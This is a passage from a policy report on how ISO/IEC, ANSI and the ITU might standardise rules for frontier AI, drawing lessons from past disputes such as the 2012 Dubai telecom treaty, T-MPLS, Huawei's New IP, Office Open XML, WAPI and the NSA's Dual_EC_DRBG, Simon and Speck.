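SC 42 published eight documents in the year to September 2025, bringing its total to 40, and had another 61 in progress. Recent additions included projects on reporting AI incidents and on risks in generative AI, but none had dangerous biological or cyber capabilities as its stated subject. One working group listed a "potential AGI related topic" among its ideas for five or more years ahead.

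The best known of the published documents is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, follow a risk process, keep records, assess the effects of its AI systems and review how well its arrangements work. The organisation chooses which of its activities the system covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It also selects safeguards from a list and documents its reasons for leaving any out.

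Independent firms, not ISO or IEC, audit organisations and issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies can check the firms. ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 completed in 2025, sets requirements for these auditors. SC 42 has begun work on guidance for organisations that implement 42001, and Singapore has a national programme to promote adoption and accreditation.

A certificate shows that an auditor found the organisation's management system met the standard for the activities the certificate covers. For the biological and cyber rule, the auditor could ask whether the developer had identified these risks, who decides on a release, and whether staff followed the company's own procedure. These checks are useful because a company that has no record of its tests, or no one responsible for acting on them, is unlikely to manage a dangerous model well.

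But the certificate does not show that a model is safe, or even that anyone outside the company has tested it. A developer could set a lenient threshold, apply it faithfully and still pass the audit. One certified company could therefore release a model that another would hold back. The certificate covers the organisation rather than a specific model, so it can remain valid when the company releases a system the auditor has never seen. By this comparison's criteria, 42001 is checkable but has little technical depth on frontier risks, and its stringency depends largely on the company.

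### Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

ISO/IEC 42119-8 comes closer to prescribing an actual test. Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, at the start of an SC 42 plenary it was hosting for representatives of more than 35 national bodies. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the aim is to make test results reproducible and comparable. The proposal builds on the testing tools and guide that IMDA, the country's digital regulator, had already developed for applications that use language models.

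The document covers benchmarking, which gives a system a fixed set of tasks and scores the results, and red teaming, in which people or other software try to make the system misbehave. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* gives the scope as quality assessment, "which encompasses safety", for systems that take text prompts and produce text. The scope also includes ways to analyse, interpret and document the results.

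Singapore presented the proposal as a new international standard, but ISO has registered it as a Technical Specification. By June 2026 it was an approved work item, and a working group had prepared a draft. The working group must still agree on the text, and then two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it. SC 42's 2025 plan had tentatively given the same number to a different document, on testing systems that continue to learn, and listed that document as five or more years away. The Singaporean proposal therefore seems to have been added to the agenda quickly.

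It belongs to a series on testing AI. Part 2, an overview that applies existing software-testing standards to AI, appeared in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 7 covers red teaming, and Part 8 builds on Part 7. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), a page from Serbia's standards body, describes Part 7 as "technology-agnostic guidance" on matters such as identifying risks and planning an assessment.

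Part 8 could supply some of what the deep version of the biological and cyber rule needs, such as agreed ways to run a benchmark and report its uncertainty. It resembles the test document in a rule split into two, where somebody else sets the release level. However, its scope doesn't mention dangerous capabilities, and safety is only one aspect of the quality it assesses. It is also limited to text. A model breaks into a network by running tools and reacting to what it finds, so a test of written answers would measure only part of that ability.

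### The American project on frontier risks

The project that most directly addresses the subject of the biological and cyber rule is national. On 16 June 2026, ANSI invited companies, government agencies, academics and civil society groups to help write INCITS 594202x, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of those risks. The framework is meant to cover all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems.

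The Frontier Model Forum supports the project, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". The group has argued for a specialised approach before, saying that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some of the most severe risks, partly because developers have to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet.

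In June, the project was still recruiting participants, and ANSI gave no date for a draft. The project's designation appears to combine its number, 594, with a publication year whose last digit is undecided. ANSI also scheduled a session on the subject at its July summit, with Meserole as moderator and speakers from Microsoft, the American standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. A "framework" will probably call for developers to set thresholds and explain how to manage them, without fixing the thresholds itself. If so, it would be more specific than 42001 but well short of the strict version of the rule.

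The finished text would be a voluntary American standard. It could still reach SC 42 in few steps, because INCITS both hosts the project and runs the American mirror group for JTC 1. ANSI could propose a new international project and offer the American text as a first draft, even before INCITS had finished it. At least five P-members would have to commit experts, and if all 49 P-members voted, 17 votes against could defeat the proposal. If the proposal passed, experts from China, Europe and elsewhere could rewrite the draft.

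They would have good grounds for doing so. ISO/IEC ask committees not to favour one country's requirements where others have different needs, and allow a limited number of options to reflect differences in law. An international version might therefore contain one set of provisions for countries that require outside testing and another for those that don't.

Alternatively, ANSI could wait until INCITS has published the framework and then propose it for adoption. This would be faster once the text existed, and would keep the wording American participants had agreed on. But ANSI would be asking other countries to accept a text they had no formal part in writing, on a politically sensitive subject, and 13 votes against could be enough to stop it.

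## What did the disputes over internet standards at the ITU show?

Governments and companies have tried several times to use the ITU to set rules for the internet, even though other bodies, such as the IETF, already wrote its standards. Anyone can join an IETF working group without paying a fee or belonging to a delegation, and network operators and software makers choose whether to adopt the protocols. In the wider arrangement, which supporters call the multistakeholder model, engineers, companies, civil society and governments share the work, and governments don't have the final say.

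These disputes are useful evidence for frontier AI because the ITU was a newcomer to the field, and most of the expertise was elsewhere.

### The treaty that split in Dubai

In December 2012, delegates from 151 Member States met in Dubai at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, which date from 1988. Governments had submitted 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries*. Even Scoop's critical commentary, *Disaster averted, but still a lot not to like*, acknowledged that many of the most problematic proposals never reached the final draft.

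The disputed texts that survived are mildly worded. Article 6 of the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) requires governments to "endeavour to ensure" that international networks are secure and robust. Under Article 7, they "should endeavour" to prevent the spread of unsolicited bulk messages. Resolution 3, which is outside the treaty articles, repeats an earlier UN statement that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" in international internet governance.

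Opponents worried about how governments might later use these texts. It is hard to block spam without inspecting messages, so a government that wanted to filter political speech could cite Article 7 as justification. Negotiators tried to meet this objection by stating in Article 1 that the Regulations do not address the content of telecommunications. They also moved disputed provisions on payments between networks out of the treaty and into a resolution.

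The preamble already committed governments to respect human rights when applying the treaty. Some states wanted to add a right for states themselves to access international telecom services. Others objected that human rights belong to individuals and that a telecoms conference should not create new ones. The conference put the clause to a vote and adopted it.

The United States refused to sign a treaty it called "inconsistent with the multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance". Britain, Sweden, Canada, Kenya and several others also said they could not sign, according to LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012). Egypt and Qatar said the same, yet both are on the ITU's official list of signatories.

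Eighty-nine ITU members signed the 2012 telecom treaty. Naharnet's *89 ITU Members Sign Controversial U.N. Telecom Treaty* (2012) reported the conference chairman's statement that 55 countries had not signed, though some of them still had to consult their capitals. The signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and 38 African states. No member of the European Union signed, and Turkey was the only signatory from the ITU's Western European region. The countries that did not sign still dominated internet traffic, according to CircleID's *WCIT-12 disappoints, more work to be done* (2012).

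The result was two treaties. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* predicted confusion in Asia, where neighbours such as Malaysia and Australia had chosen different sides. Evidence of that confusion has been hard to find since. European governments later surveyed their operators and found none that used either version of the Regulations, and no case where having two versions had caused a problem. The RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet states, found in its own survey that operators there do apply the Regulations, sometimes by citing them in contracts. The ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) summarises both surveys, and each could be right about its own region.

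The wording adopted in Dubai depended on the forum. The conference could settle a clause by majority vote, and it adopted one that a study group would have dropped, because a single government can block a regulatory text there. How much the wording mattered depended on states' interests. The states that refused the new text had the networks and the traffic, their operators relied on commercial contracts, and they lost nothing obvious by staying with the 1988 text.

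Governments have argued ever since about whether to try again. Three expert groups have reviewed the Regulations since 2017, and the latest finished in January 2026 without agreement. Some of its members wanted to suspend the discussion, while others wanted another expert group or a new treaty conference. The RCC proposed holding that conference in the country that hosts the next WTSA in 2028. It argued that states with no interest in the treaty should not be able to stop others from improving it.

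Some members wanted a revised treaty to cover AI. One participant, Hill, drafted clauses under which governments would ensure that AI never had full autonomous control of critical systems in the international telecom network. Other members replied that a treaty is too inflexible for technology that changes this fast. That objection would apply even more strongly to frontier models.

Governments took the argument to the Doha conference in November 2026. African countries filed an amendment on the review process two days before the opening, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Some governments wanted to reopen negotiations, while others wanted to end the review. As CircleID pointed out, the ITU's closing announcement does not explain what they decided. The ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users.

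Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, argues that open conflict over internet governance at the ITU is fading. She credits this largely to the US decision to give up oversight of ICANN, which coordinates domain names. Alexander managed that transition for the US government, so she has reason to judge it favourably. The proposals in Doha suggest that at least the treaty dispute continues.

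### Two maintenance standards for one protocol

A more technical dispute, from about 2006 to 2012, concerned MPLS, a way of moving data across large networks. A router attaches a short label to each packet, and later routers read the label to forward the packet. The IETF designed MPLS and controls its specification. Telecom operators wanted a version for their transport networks, the high-capacity lines that carry other traffic over long distances. They wanted it to have maintenance tools like those on their older optical systems. ITU-T's Study Group 15 set out to write this version, called Transport MPLS or T-MPLS.

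The ITU-T designers reused parts of the IETF's protocol and gave some of them new meanings. Bryant and Morrow (2009), in *Uncoordinated Protocol Development Considered Harmful*, describe the main conflicts:

| Part of the protocol | Purpose in the IETF's design | What the T-MPLS designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live counter | Falls at each step, so that a misdirected packet expires instead of circling for ever | Considered letting some nodes raise it, in order to steer maintenance messages |
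| Labels 16 and above | Ordinary labels that any router may assign | Reserved some of them for special handling |
| Label 14 | Marks maintenance messages defined in a 2002 ITU-T text | Changed how routers swap labels, so that each one would check for label 14 |
| "Experimental" bits | In practice, show the priority of the traffic | Used them to mark levels of maintenance |

The last of these conflicts came from a misleading name. The IETF had labelled the bits "experimental" because it had not finished defining their use, and equipment makers then built hardware that treated them as priority markings. The T-MPLS designers didn't know this history and assumed the bits were free to use.

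Bryant and Morrow consider it unsafe to rely on running the two versions on separate networks, as a defender of T-MPLS might propose, because nobody can guarantee that the networks will always stay separate, especially during a fault. Both versions carried the same identifying code, so a router could not detect that it had received a packet of the wrong version.

This is the IETF side's account. Bryant and Morrow edited it for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, and both worked at Cisco, a leading maker of MPLS routers. But they also include a mistake the IETF made in 1994, when it published a method for sending internet traffic over optical telephone networks and wrongly stated that the data needed no scrambling. Networks lost or misread data as a result, and experts from ITU-T and ANSI helped the IETF correct the specification.

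The two bodies set up a joint team, and ITU-T abandoned T-MPLS. The IETF would define the protocol for its replacement, MPLS-TP, and ITU-T Recommendations would refer to the IETF's documents. Operators that had already installed T-MPLS faced a risky changeover, and everyone waited longer for the improvements. Bryant and Morrow nevertheless presented the arrangement as a model for others, but Petch (2009) wrote on an IETF mailing list that June that the differences had "just been moved to another forum".

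Petch was right about the maintenance tools, which operators use to check that a path works and to find faults. The IETF built on the tools MPLS already had. A group of operators and manufacturers, prominently including Chinese companies, preferred tools derived from Ethernet, which some had already installed. They took their version to ITU-T as a draft Recommendation, G.8113.1. Some governments objected, so Study Group 15 could not approve the draft and it went to WTSA. In November 2012 the assembly approved it alongside G.8113.2, which uses the IETF's tools. The IETF then assigned the Ethernet-based version its own code so that equipment could distinguish the two. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to both groups of operators had reason to build both.

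Installed equipment and sales explain what each side wanted, but not why the dispute ended with two official standards. The forum mattered a good deal to that outcome, because a group that had lost the technical argument in the IETF could bring the same design to a body with different members and rules. WTSA ended the deadlock in the study group by giving both sides what they wanted.

### Huawei's New IP

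In September 2019, Huawei proposed that ITU-T begin work on a new set of network protocols called "New IP". China Mobile, China Unicom and CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, supported the proposal, according to NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns*. Its sponsors wanted long-term research leading to what the proposal called a "top-down design for the future network". The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that supports the IETF and promotes an open internet, quoted that phrase with alarm.

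The proposal went first to ITU-T's advisory group, whose approval could have spread the work across several study groups. Huawei also took it to a focus group on the networks of 2030, presenting New IP as the way to support uses the group was considering, such as holographic calls and machines that need extremely fast responses. The Internet Society's *An analysis of the New IP proposal to the ITU-T* (2020) replied that the IETF, IEEE and other bodies were already adding capabilities to existing protocols.

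Several organisations objected from inside the ITU. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions, used its membership to send a formal response. Hogewoning, who explained the decision on its website, thought the long-term aim was plainly to replace the internet's basic protocols, though the proposal did not state this. ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, also refused its support in a position paper. Many of its members bought Huawei equipment at the time, so the opponents included potential customers as well as rival engineers.

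The IETF replied on 30 March 2020 in its *Response to LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2020). It said it had seen no evidence of a need for a "monolithic" new protocol designed from the top down, according to the text that CERNET (2020), China's education and research network, reprinted. The sponsors had stated that the current network was designed for only telephones and computers, but the IETF pointed out that its protocols already connected a very broad range of devices.

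The Internet Society recounts that in July 2020 the sponsors brought the idea back to two study groups under another name, "Future Vertical Communications Networks". The focus group had finished its work the month before. It had produced two reports and an architecture document but made no formal contact with other standards bodies, and its analysis of what existing networks lacked was "very high-level", according to *Internet Evolution Approaches* (Badran, 2022). ITU-T did not adopt New IP, and the internet still runs on the IETF's protocols. Before the Doha conference, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) again opposed alternative network models that would centralise control over routing and addressing in the ITU.

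New IP probably failed because few of the companies outside China that would have had to buy and run the new equipment saw a need for it, and a Recommendation could not have forced them to adopt it. The ITU's procedures also helped the objectors, because opening a new topic requires consensus among the companies present as well as the governments. Other ITU members were largely responsible for stopping the proposal at an early stage, although it is sometimes cited as proof that the ITU is an easy route for Chinese industrial policy. But those members had been following the work for some time, and a proposal that attracted less attention might have got further.

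### Facial recognition standards

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. It also reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. If so, companies that draft an ITU standard are in effect writing rules for countries that had no part in drafting it.

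The ITU's process for technical texts makes this possible, because a draft that nobody contests is approved directly. Opponents of New IP had engineers and a professional interest in the internet's design, but people who might object to a facial recognition standard, such as privacy lawyers or the people the cameras would film, seldom have a delegation at a study group.

It is harder to establish how far countries then adopt such texts. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide from a human rights organisation, supports the general idea that ITU-T standards influence regulation around the world. The RCC survey found contracts that cited ITU-T Recommendations, and some governments showed the expert group how they use the telecom Regulations in national law. The 2012 text of the Regulations also supports this idea by stating that authorised operators should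 comply with relevant Recommendations as far as practicable.

All of this evidence concerns telecom operators, and a government has no treaty commitment to follow a Recommendation on cameras. A law or public tender that cited the facial recognition standards would prove that they had become policy. A country's purchase of Chinese cameras would not, because Chinese companies were already the largest makers of surveillance cameras and could offer low prices and Chinese government finance. A city that bought their equipment for those reasons would have ended up with much the same system if ITU-T had never discussed the subject.

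The market therefore explains most of what happened, though the forum may also have had an effect. A UN agency's approval can reassure a ministry without its own specialists, and a supplier whose product already matches the standard has an advantage in any tender that cites it. For frontier AI, this would matter most in countries that import their models. A weak ITU test for dangerous capabilities could become the official test in dozens of them because their regulators had no alternative.

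### The case for the ITU

Much of the criticism of the ITU comes from countries and companies that benefit from the current arrangements. When the Dubai conference closed, the ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. The signatories had their own reasons to want a treaty. One new provision, for example, calls on governments to encourage local exchange points, which can save a poor country the cost of sending its internet traffic abroad and back.

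The IETF is open to everyone in principle, but in practice an engineer needs years of experience and an employer willing to pay for the time. Countries without large technology companies have few such engineers, but at an ITU conference their governments have the same vote as the American government. The RCC argues that richer countries have regional technology agreements that are closed to outsiders, and then lose interest in the global treaty. Russia's membership gives the RCC strategic reasons to argue this, but the point is fair enough for small states that belong to no such bloc.

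The ITU also has a strong record in its own field. Phone numbers work from abroad because countries follow a common numbering plan, Recommendation E.164, which the IETF itself treats as under ITU-T's control. Satellites and radio services can share the airwaves because governments accept the Radio Regulations. A 12-member board interprets these rules when countries disagree.

In February 2012, ten months before Dubai, 153 of the 165 states at a conference on radio spectrum signed a revision of the Radio Regulations, according to Satellite Markets' *153 countries Sign Treaty Governing Spectrum and Satellite orbits at WARC 2012* (2012). The same organisation, with the same members, then got 89 signatures for the telecom treaty, so one-state-one-vote rules can't explain the difference. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so every government is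 better off with an agreed plan. In Dubai, many governments thought they would be better off without a new treaty.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Some AI standards resemble internet protocols. Agents from different companies need a common method to identify themselves to one another, and the ITU's priorities after Doha include AI standards for interoperability. The MPLS dispute is a direct warning for that work. The biological and cyber release rule is different, because models will work even if their developers use different tests.

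This difference affects whether bad standards get adopted. A protocol is useful only if others adopt it, so companies can ignore a poor one with little harm to anyone except the people who wrote it. New IP would probably have been ignored even if ITU-T had approved it. But if developers can choose between two safety rules, the weaker one will tend to spread because it costs less to follow, and a lack of adoption wouldn't show whether the stricter one was any good.

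Duplicate standards would also do more harm in AI safety than in networking. Operators and manufacturers had to pay to support two sets of MPLS tools, so they had every reason to complain. Two official tests for dangerous capabilities would suit AI developers well, since each could use the test its model was more likely to pass, and customers would not notice because no network would fail. Forum shopping is therefore a greater danger for safety rules than it was for protocols, and a compromise like the one at WTSA in 2012, which gave each side a standard, would be close to the worst result.

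Refusing to accept a rule would also have different consequences for AI than it did for telecommunications. After 2012, calls and data kept crossing between countries that had signed the treaty and countries that had not, because both sides wanted the connection. If a country rejects a rule on releasing AI models, its developers can keep releasing models that people elsewhere will use, or that criminals will use against them. The countries that accepted the rule would then bear the costs of compliance while still facing much of the risk from models released abroad.

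Dubai showed that a majority of governments can adopt a text but can't make it effective in the countries that host the industry. The same lesson applies to AI almost unchanged. The United States would again be the obvious country to refuse, since it proposed in 2026 to bar ITU work in support of AI governance, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*.

Weakening the text might not bring such a government back. The articles that helped split the ITU in 2012 mostly committed states only to "endeavour" to act, and negotiators had already added a sentence saying the treaty did not cover content. The states that refused to sign objected to having the subject in an ITU treaty at all. Supporters of an AI release rule could replace every number in it with the word "appropriate", and the United States might still refuse to join. They would then have given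 up the rule's technical detail without gaining US support.

Radio may be a better comparison than the internet. A badly run transmitter harms its neighbours, as a badly tested model could, and governments have accepted binding limits on transmitters for decades. They have some of the same interest in limiting AI, since a pathogen made with a model's help could spread back to the developer's own country. But engineers can measure radio interference as soon as it begins. Governments would have to agree on limits for frontier models before the harm had happened, while they still disagreed about how likely it was.

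## What did the contested votes at ISO and IEC show?

Disputes at ISO and IEC usually end in a ballot of national bodies, so the winner and the margin are easier to see than at the ITU. Microsoft won such a ballot in 2008 for its own file format. China lost one in 2006, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed to get two ciphers through a committee that had accepted a much worse NSA design in 2005.

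### Microsoft's document format

Office Open XML is the format in which Microsoft Office saves documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft took its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which made it a standard of about 6,000 pages. In December 2006 Ecma, a Category A liaison, submitted the text to JTC 1's fast-track procedure. ISO already had a standard for such files, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Both sides lobbied heavily, and Microsoft accused IBM of running a global campaign to keep the new format out of ISO.

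National bodies had a month to review the text and five months to vote. When the ballot closed on 2 September 2007, 51 had voted for it, 18 against, and 18 had abstained. ISO's announcement, reprinted in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), confirmed that the draft had failed both the two-thirds test and the one-quarter test:

| Ballot | P-members' votes in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) |
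|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) |
| March 2008 | 75% | 10 of 71 (14%) |

One fewer vote against would have met the one-quarter test. To meet the two-thirds test, five P-members would have had to switch from no to yes, or seven from no to abstention, since abstentions don't count.

Some of the 17 supporters had only just become P-members. Updegrove's *P Country Upgrades Continue* (2007) counted eleven national bodies that upgraded to P-member of JTC 1 shortly before the deadline. An upgrade affects only the two-thirds test, because the other test counts every national body's vote. Of the five that Updegrove names, Malta, Côte d'Ivoire, Jamaica and Uruguay voted for the format and Ecuador voted against. Of the 30 older P-members, 14 voted against. Updegrove's law firm represented the consortium that developed OpenDocument, but the votes clearly show that the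 new P-members opposed the format less often than the older ones.

Membership of SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats, rose from 23 to 48 in the eight months before the ballot closed. Many of the new members then ignored its other work. SC 34 ballots were void unless more than half of the P-members responded, and in late September only seven of 38 had answered one that was about to close. Updegrove's *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007) includes the secretariat's pleas to members. In November a minor amendment got exactly the 20 responses it needed, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 901* (2007). The 18 members that did not respond included newcomers such as Lebanon, Pakistan and Venezuela, but also the United States and South Korea. One reader told Updegrove that two of the earlier failed ballots would have fallen short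 under the old membership too, so the influx probably worsened an existing problem.

National committees had similar surges in membership. Norway's grew from six or seven members to 30. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered two business partners "marketing contributions" if they joined the committee and voted yes. Microsoft retracted the offer and said the employee had broken company policy. The Swedish standards body then invalidated its own vote because one company had voted more than once. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, voted for conditional approval (NIST, 2007), and ANSI cast the country's vote in favour, with comments.

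The September votes came with about 3,500 comments. Officials removed duplicates, which left just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, according to ISO (2008). Delegates had time to discuss about a fifth of Ecma's proposed changes and voted on the rest without discussion. National bodies then had until 29 March to change their votes, and enough did for the draft to pass both tests.

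Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) put support for the format at 86% of all votes, including those of observers. Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard* gave ISO's figure as 75%, which counts only P-members, whose votes decide the two-thirds test. If 32 P-members voted, as in the earlier ballot, 24 were in favour, and the draft would have failed if three of those had voted no.

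ISO's explanation was that the revisions had satisfied enough of the critics, which is at least partly true. The Czech body, for example, considered the changes and switched to yes, and even the editor of the OpenDocument standard praised the process. But in Norway the standards body's managers changed the vote to yes although most of the committee wanted to keep it at no. The committee's chair protested, according to Leenaars's *News flash* (2008). Leenaars, who supported OpenDocument, added that China, India, Brazil, Canada, South Africa and Iran had still voted against. The European Commission asked several national bodies about alleged irregularities, according to EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO*.

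Recruiting new members can't by itself explain the result, since the first ballot failed even after they joined. It did bring the format close to approval, and Microsoft and Ecma then had the staff to answer a thousand objections in a few months, which few other sponsors could have done.

### The appeals, and what ISO and IEC changed

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and IEC advised their technical boards to take the appeals no further, because JTC 1 had followed its rules and the national bodies were responsible for their own votes. The boards let publication go ahead in August 2008, as ISO (2008) announced. The next month, open-source software representatives from six developing countries, including Brazil and South Africa, declared that they would no longer consider ISO standards automatically valid for government use. DIN, which had voted yes, found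 no serious breach of the rules but concluded that the fast-track procedure needed amending.

The early reforms were modest. Sweden's standards body now requires members to take part in the work before they can vote. In November 2008 JTC 1 resolved that a market sometimes needs more than one standard for the same purpose, which in effect defended the outcome. A group reviewing the rules recommended that future ballot resolution meetings run much like the one in Geneva.

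A larger change came in October 2026, when the new adoption process replaced the fast track. The new process doesn't allow a faulty text to be renegotiated, so a document with a thousand open issues would have to go through the normal stages or be dropped. This prevents a text from being approved the way Office Open XML was, but it doesn't address sudden surges in membership. Updegrove considered making new members wait six months before they could vote, but saw that this would also exclude genuinely interested countries that learned of a proposal late.

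### China's wireless security protocol

Anyone nearby can pick up a Wi-Fi signal, so Wi-Fi needs encryption, and its original encryption was weak. The IEEE developed a replacement, 802.11i, while China developed its own, WAPI, and planned to require it in equipment sold in the country. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to Ellinger (2006). China postponed the requirement after the US government objected. Approval of WAPI by ISO and IEC would have made the requirement easier to defend under trade law, which favours national rules based on international standards.

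China's first fast-track submission of WAPI ended in a procedural dispute. A revised text went forward outside the fast track, while 802.11i stayed on it. Over the next year the two sides met in Orlando, Geneva, Beijing and elsewhere, but didn't agree on how to reconcile the protocols. China resubmitted WAPI in October 2005, and national bodies voted on both protocols until 7 March 2006.

WAPI lost by 17 votes to 8, and 802.11i passed by 24 to 3, according to an ISO statement reported by IT World Canada. WAPI fell 9 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. InformationWeek reported support of 22% for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i, citing leaked documents that may have been based on a different count of members. Some national bodies commented that WAPI's development had been relatively closed. The market had also largely settled on 802.11i by then.

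The Chinese group behind WAPI called the result unacceptable. It said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled national bodies, and blamed Intel's dominance of wireless standards, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. A statement carried by CERNET also said 802.11i had hundreds of technical loopholes. The group accused its opponents of "dirty tricks", though Mail & Guardian noted the Chinese news agency's report gave no details. A meeting in June 2006 confirmed the result.

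The complaint about Intel deserves some weight, because a multinational can join mirror committees in many countries, while the Chinese government controls only one vote. China also couldn't stop the rival text, 802.11i, which passed easily at ISO and IEC even though three national bodies voted against it. In an ITU study group, by contrast, one government's objection can block a regulatory standard.

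China said it would continue to promote WAPI and use it at home, and it kept objecting at ISO. In 2022 the chair of the IEEE's Wi-Fi group was still answering ballot comments from the Chinese national body, by then about the 2020 edition of the IEEE standard (Stanley, 2022). A country with a large market can lose a vote and still require its own technology within its borders, as long as it is willing to face trade disputes.

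### A flawed random number generator

Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. ISO/IEC 18031, published in 2005, included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NSA delegates had proposed. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose the points could know a secret number that links them, and could use it to work out the generator's internal state from a short stretch of output and then predict every later number.

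In 2007, mathematicians in private industry showed publicly that the design could hide such a back door. ISO withdrew its approval only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked internal documents in 2013. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reports that, according to those documents, the agency had steered the generator through four ISO meetings and considered its approval a success. The committee's experts had therefore missed the problem, or failed to act on it, for about eight years, although it was public for six of them.

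### Simon and Speck

In 2014 ANSI, the American national body, proposed two more NSA designs, the ciphers Simon and Speck, to SC 27, the subcommittee for security. ANSI said it had only forwarded the proposal and did not endorse it. The ciphers were meant for small devices such as door locks and light bulbs. The NSA wanted companies that sell to the US government to build the ciphers into their products, and expected them to be more likely to do so if the ciphers were an international standard. Two members of the NSA's design team became the project's editors, so they were responsible for answering other countries' comments.

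In *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (Newcastle University, 2016), a British delegate described the objections to the NSA's ciphers after a meeting in Tampa in April 2016. The working group normally expected a cipher to have been public for four or five years, but these had been public for only 16 months when the NSA proposed them. One version encrypted data in blocks of 48 bits, so a user would have to change the key after about 100 megabytes. The NSA argued in 2015 that research into attacks on the ciphers had levelled off, but researchers published better attacks within six months.

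Experts also asked how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds, the repeated steps by which the ciphers scramble data. More rounds make a cipher slower but leave a larger margin over the best known attack. The NSA eventually published an explanation in 2017, claiming a margin of at least 25% for every version. Delegates calculated from the NSA's own figures that no version of Speck had a margin above about 18%. The editors replied that the critics had misunderstood the text, and refused to elaborate.

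Dual_EC_DRBG was part of the argument throughout. Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin listed it beside Simon and Speck in *A Statement on Standardization*, which presented the issue to fellow cryptographers. Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Menn that he did not trust the designers. German and Japanese experts had doubts too. Some delegates in Tampa demanded proof that the ciphers contained no back door. The NSA answered, correctly, that nobody can prove this for a block cipher, and that no cipher in the existing standards came with such a proof.

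At the Tampa meeting, experts voted 16 to 8 against moving the draft to the next stage. The NSA later dropped the 48-bit version, and then every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. National bodies voted three times:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The August result was just above two-thirds in favor, which can be enough for consensus at that stage. But at the next meeting the editors refused to say whether the NSA had known of the published attacks when it released the ciphers, or whether it knew of others. The working group decided that sustained opposition remained and called another ballot. In April 2018, 16 countries met in Wuhan. Eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. SC 27 confirmed the decision.

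NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* points out that a solid majority supported the ciphers in each ballot, though short of an "effective 75%". That threshold applies later, once a text becomes a draft standard and no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative. About a third were negative in every ballot, so the text would have failed at that stage. The paper also states that the NSA knows of no way to exploit either cipher, and cites more than 70 research papers in support of their security.

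The critics never showed that the ciphers were unsafe. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported them because nobody had broken them, and the working group stated that the cancellation was not a judgement on their security or quality. The group rejected them because the designers would not explain enough. That seems a reasonable policy for a cipher, especially since similar ones already existed and users lost little when these two were refused.

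The two NSA cases ended differently mainly because experts knew more about the sponsor in the second. By 2014 they had the Snowden documents and the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, so they came to the meetings suspicious. It also helped that the full designs were public and any cryptographer could attack them, though publication alone had not been enough in 2007.

Even this defeat was incomplete. In October 2018, six months after SC 27 cancelled its project, SC 31, the subcommittee for automatic identification, published Simon as a standard for radio tags (ISO 2018). It published Speck in November (IEC 2018). The second edition of the Speck standard, from March 2026, still allows blocks of 64 and 96 bits (ISO 2026), although the NSA had given up those sizes in SC 27.

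### Who could check a frontier AI standard?

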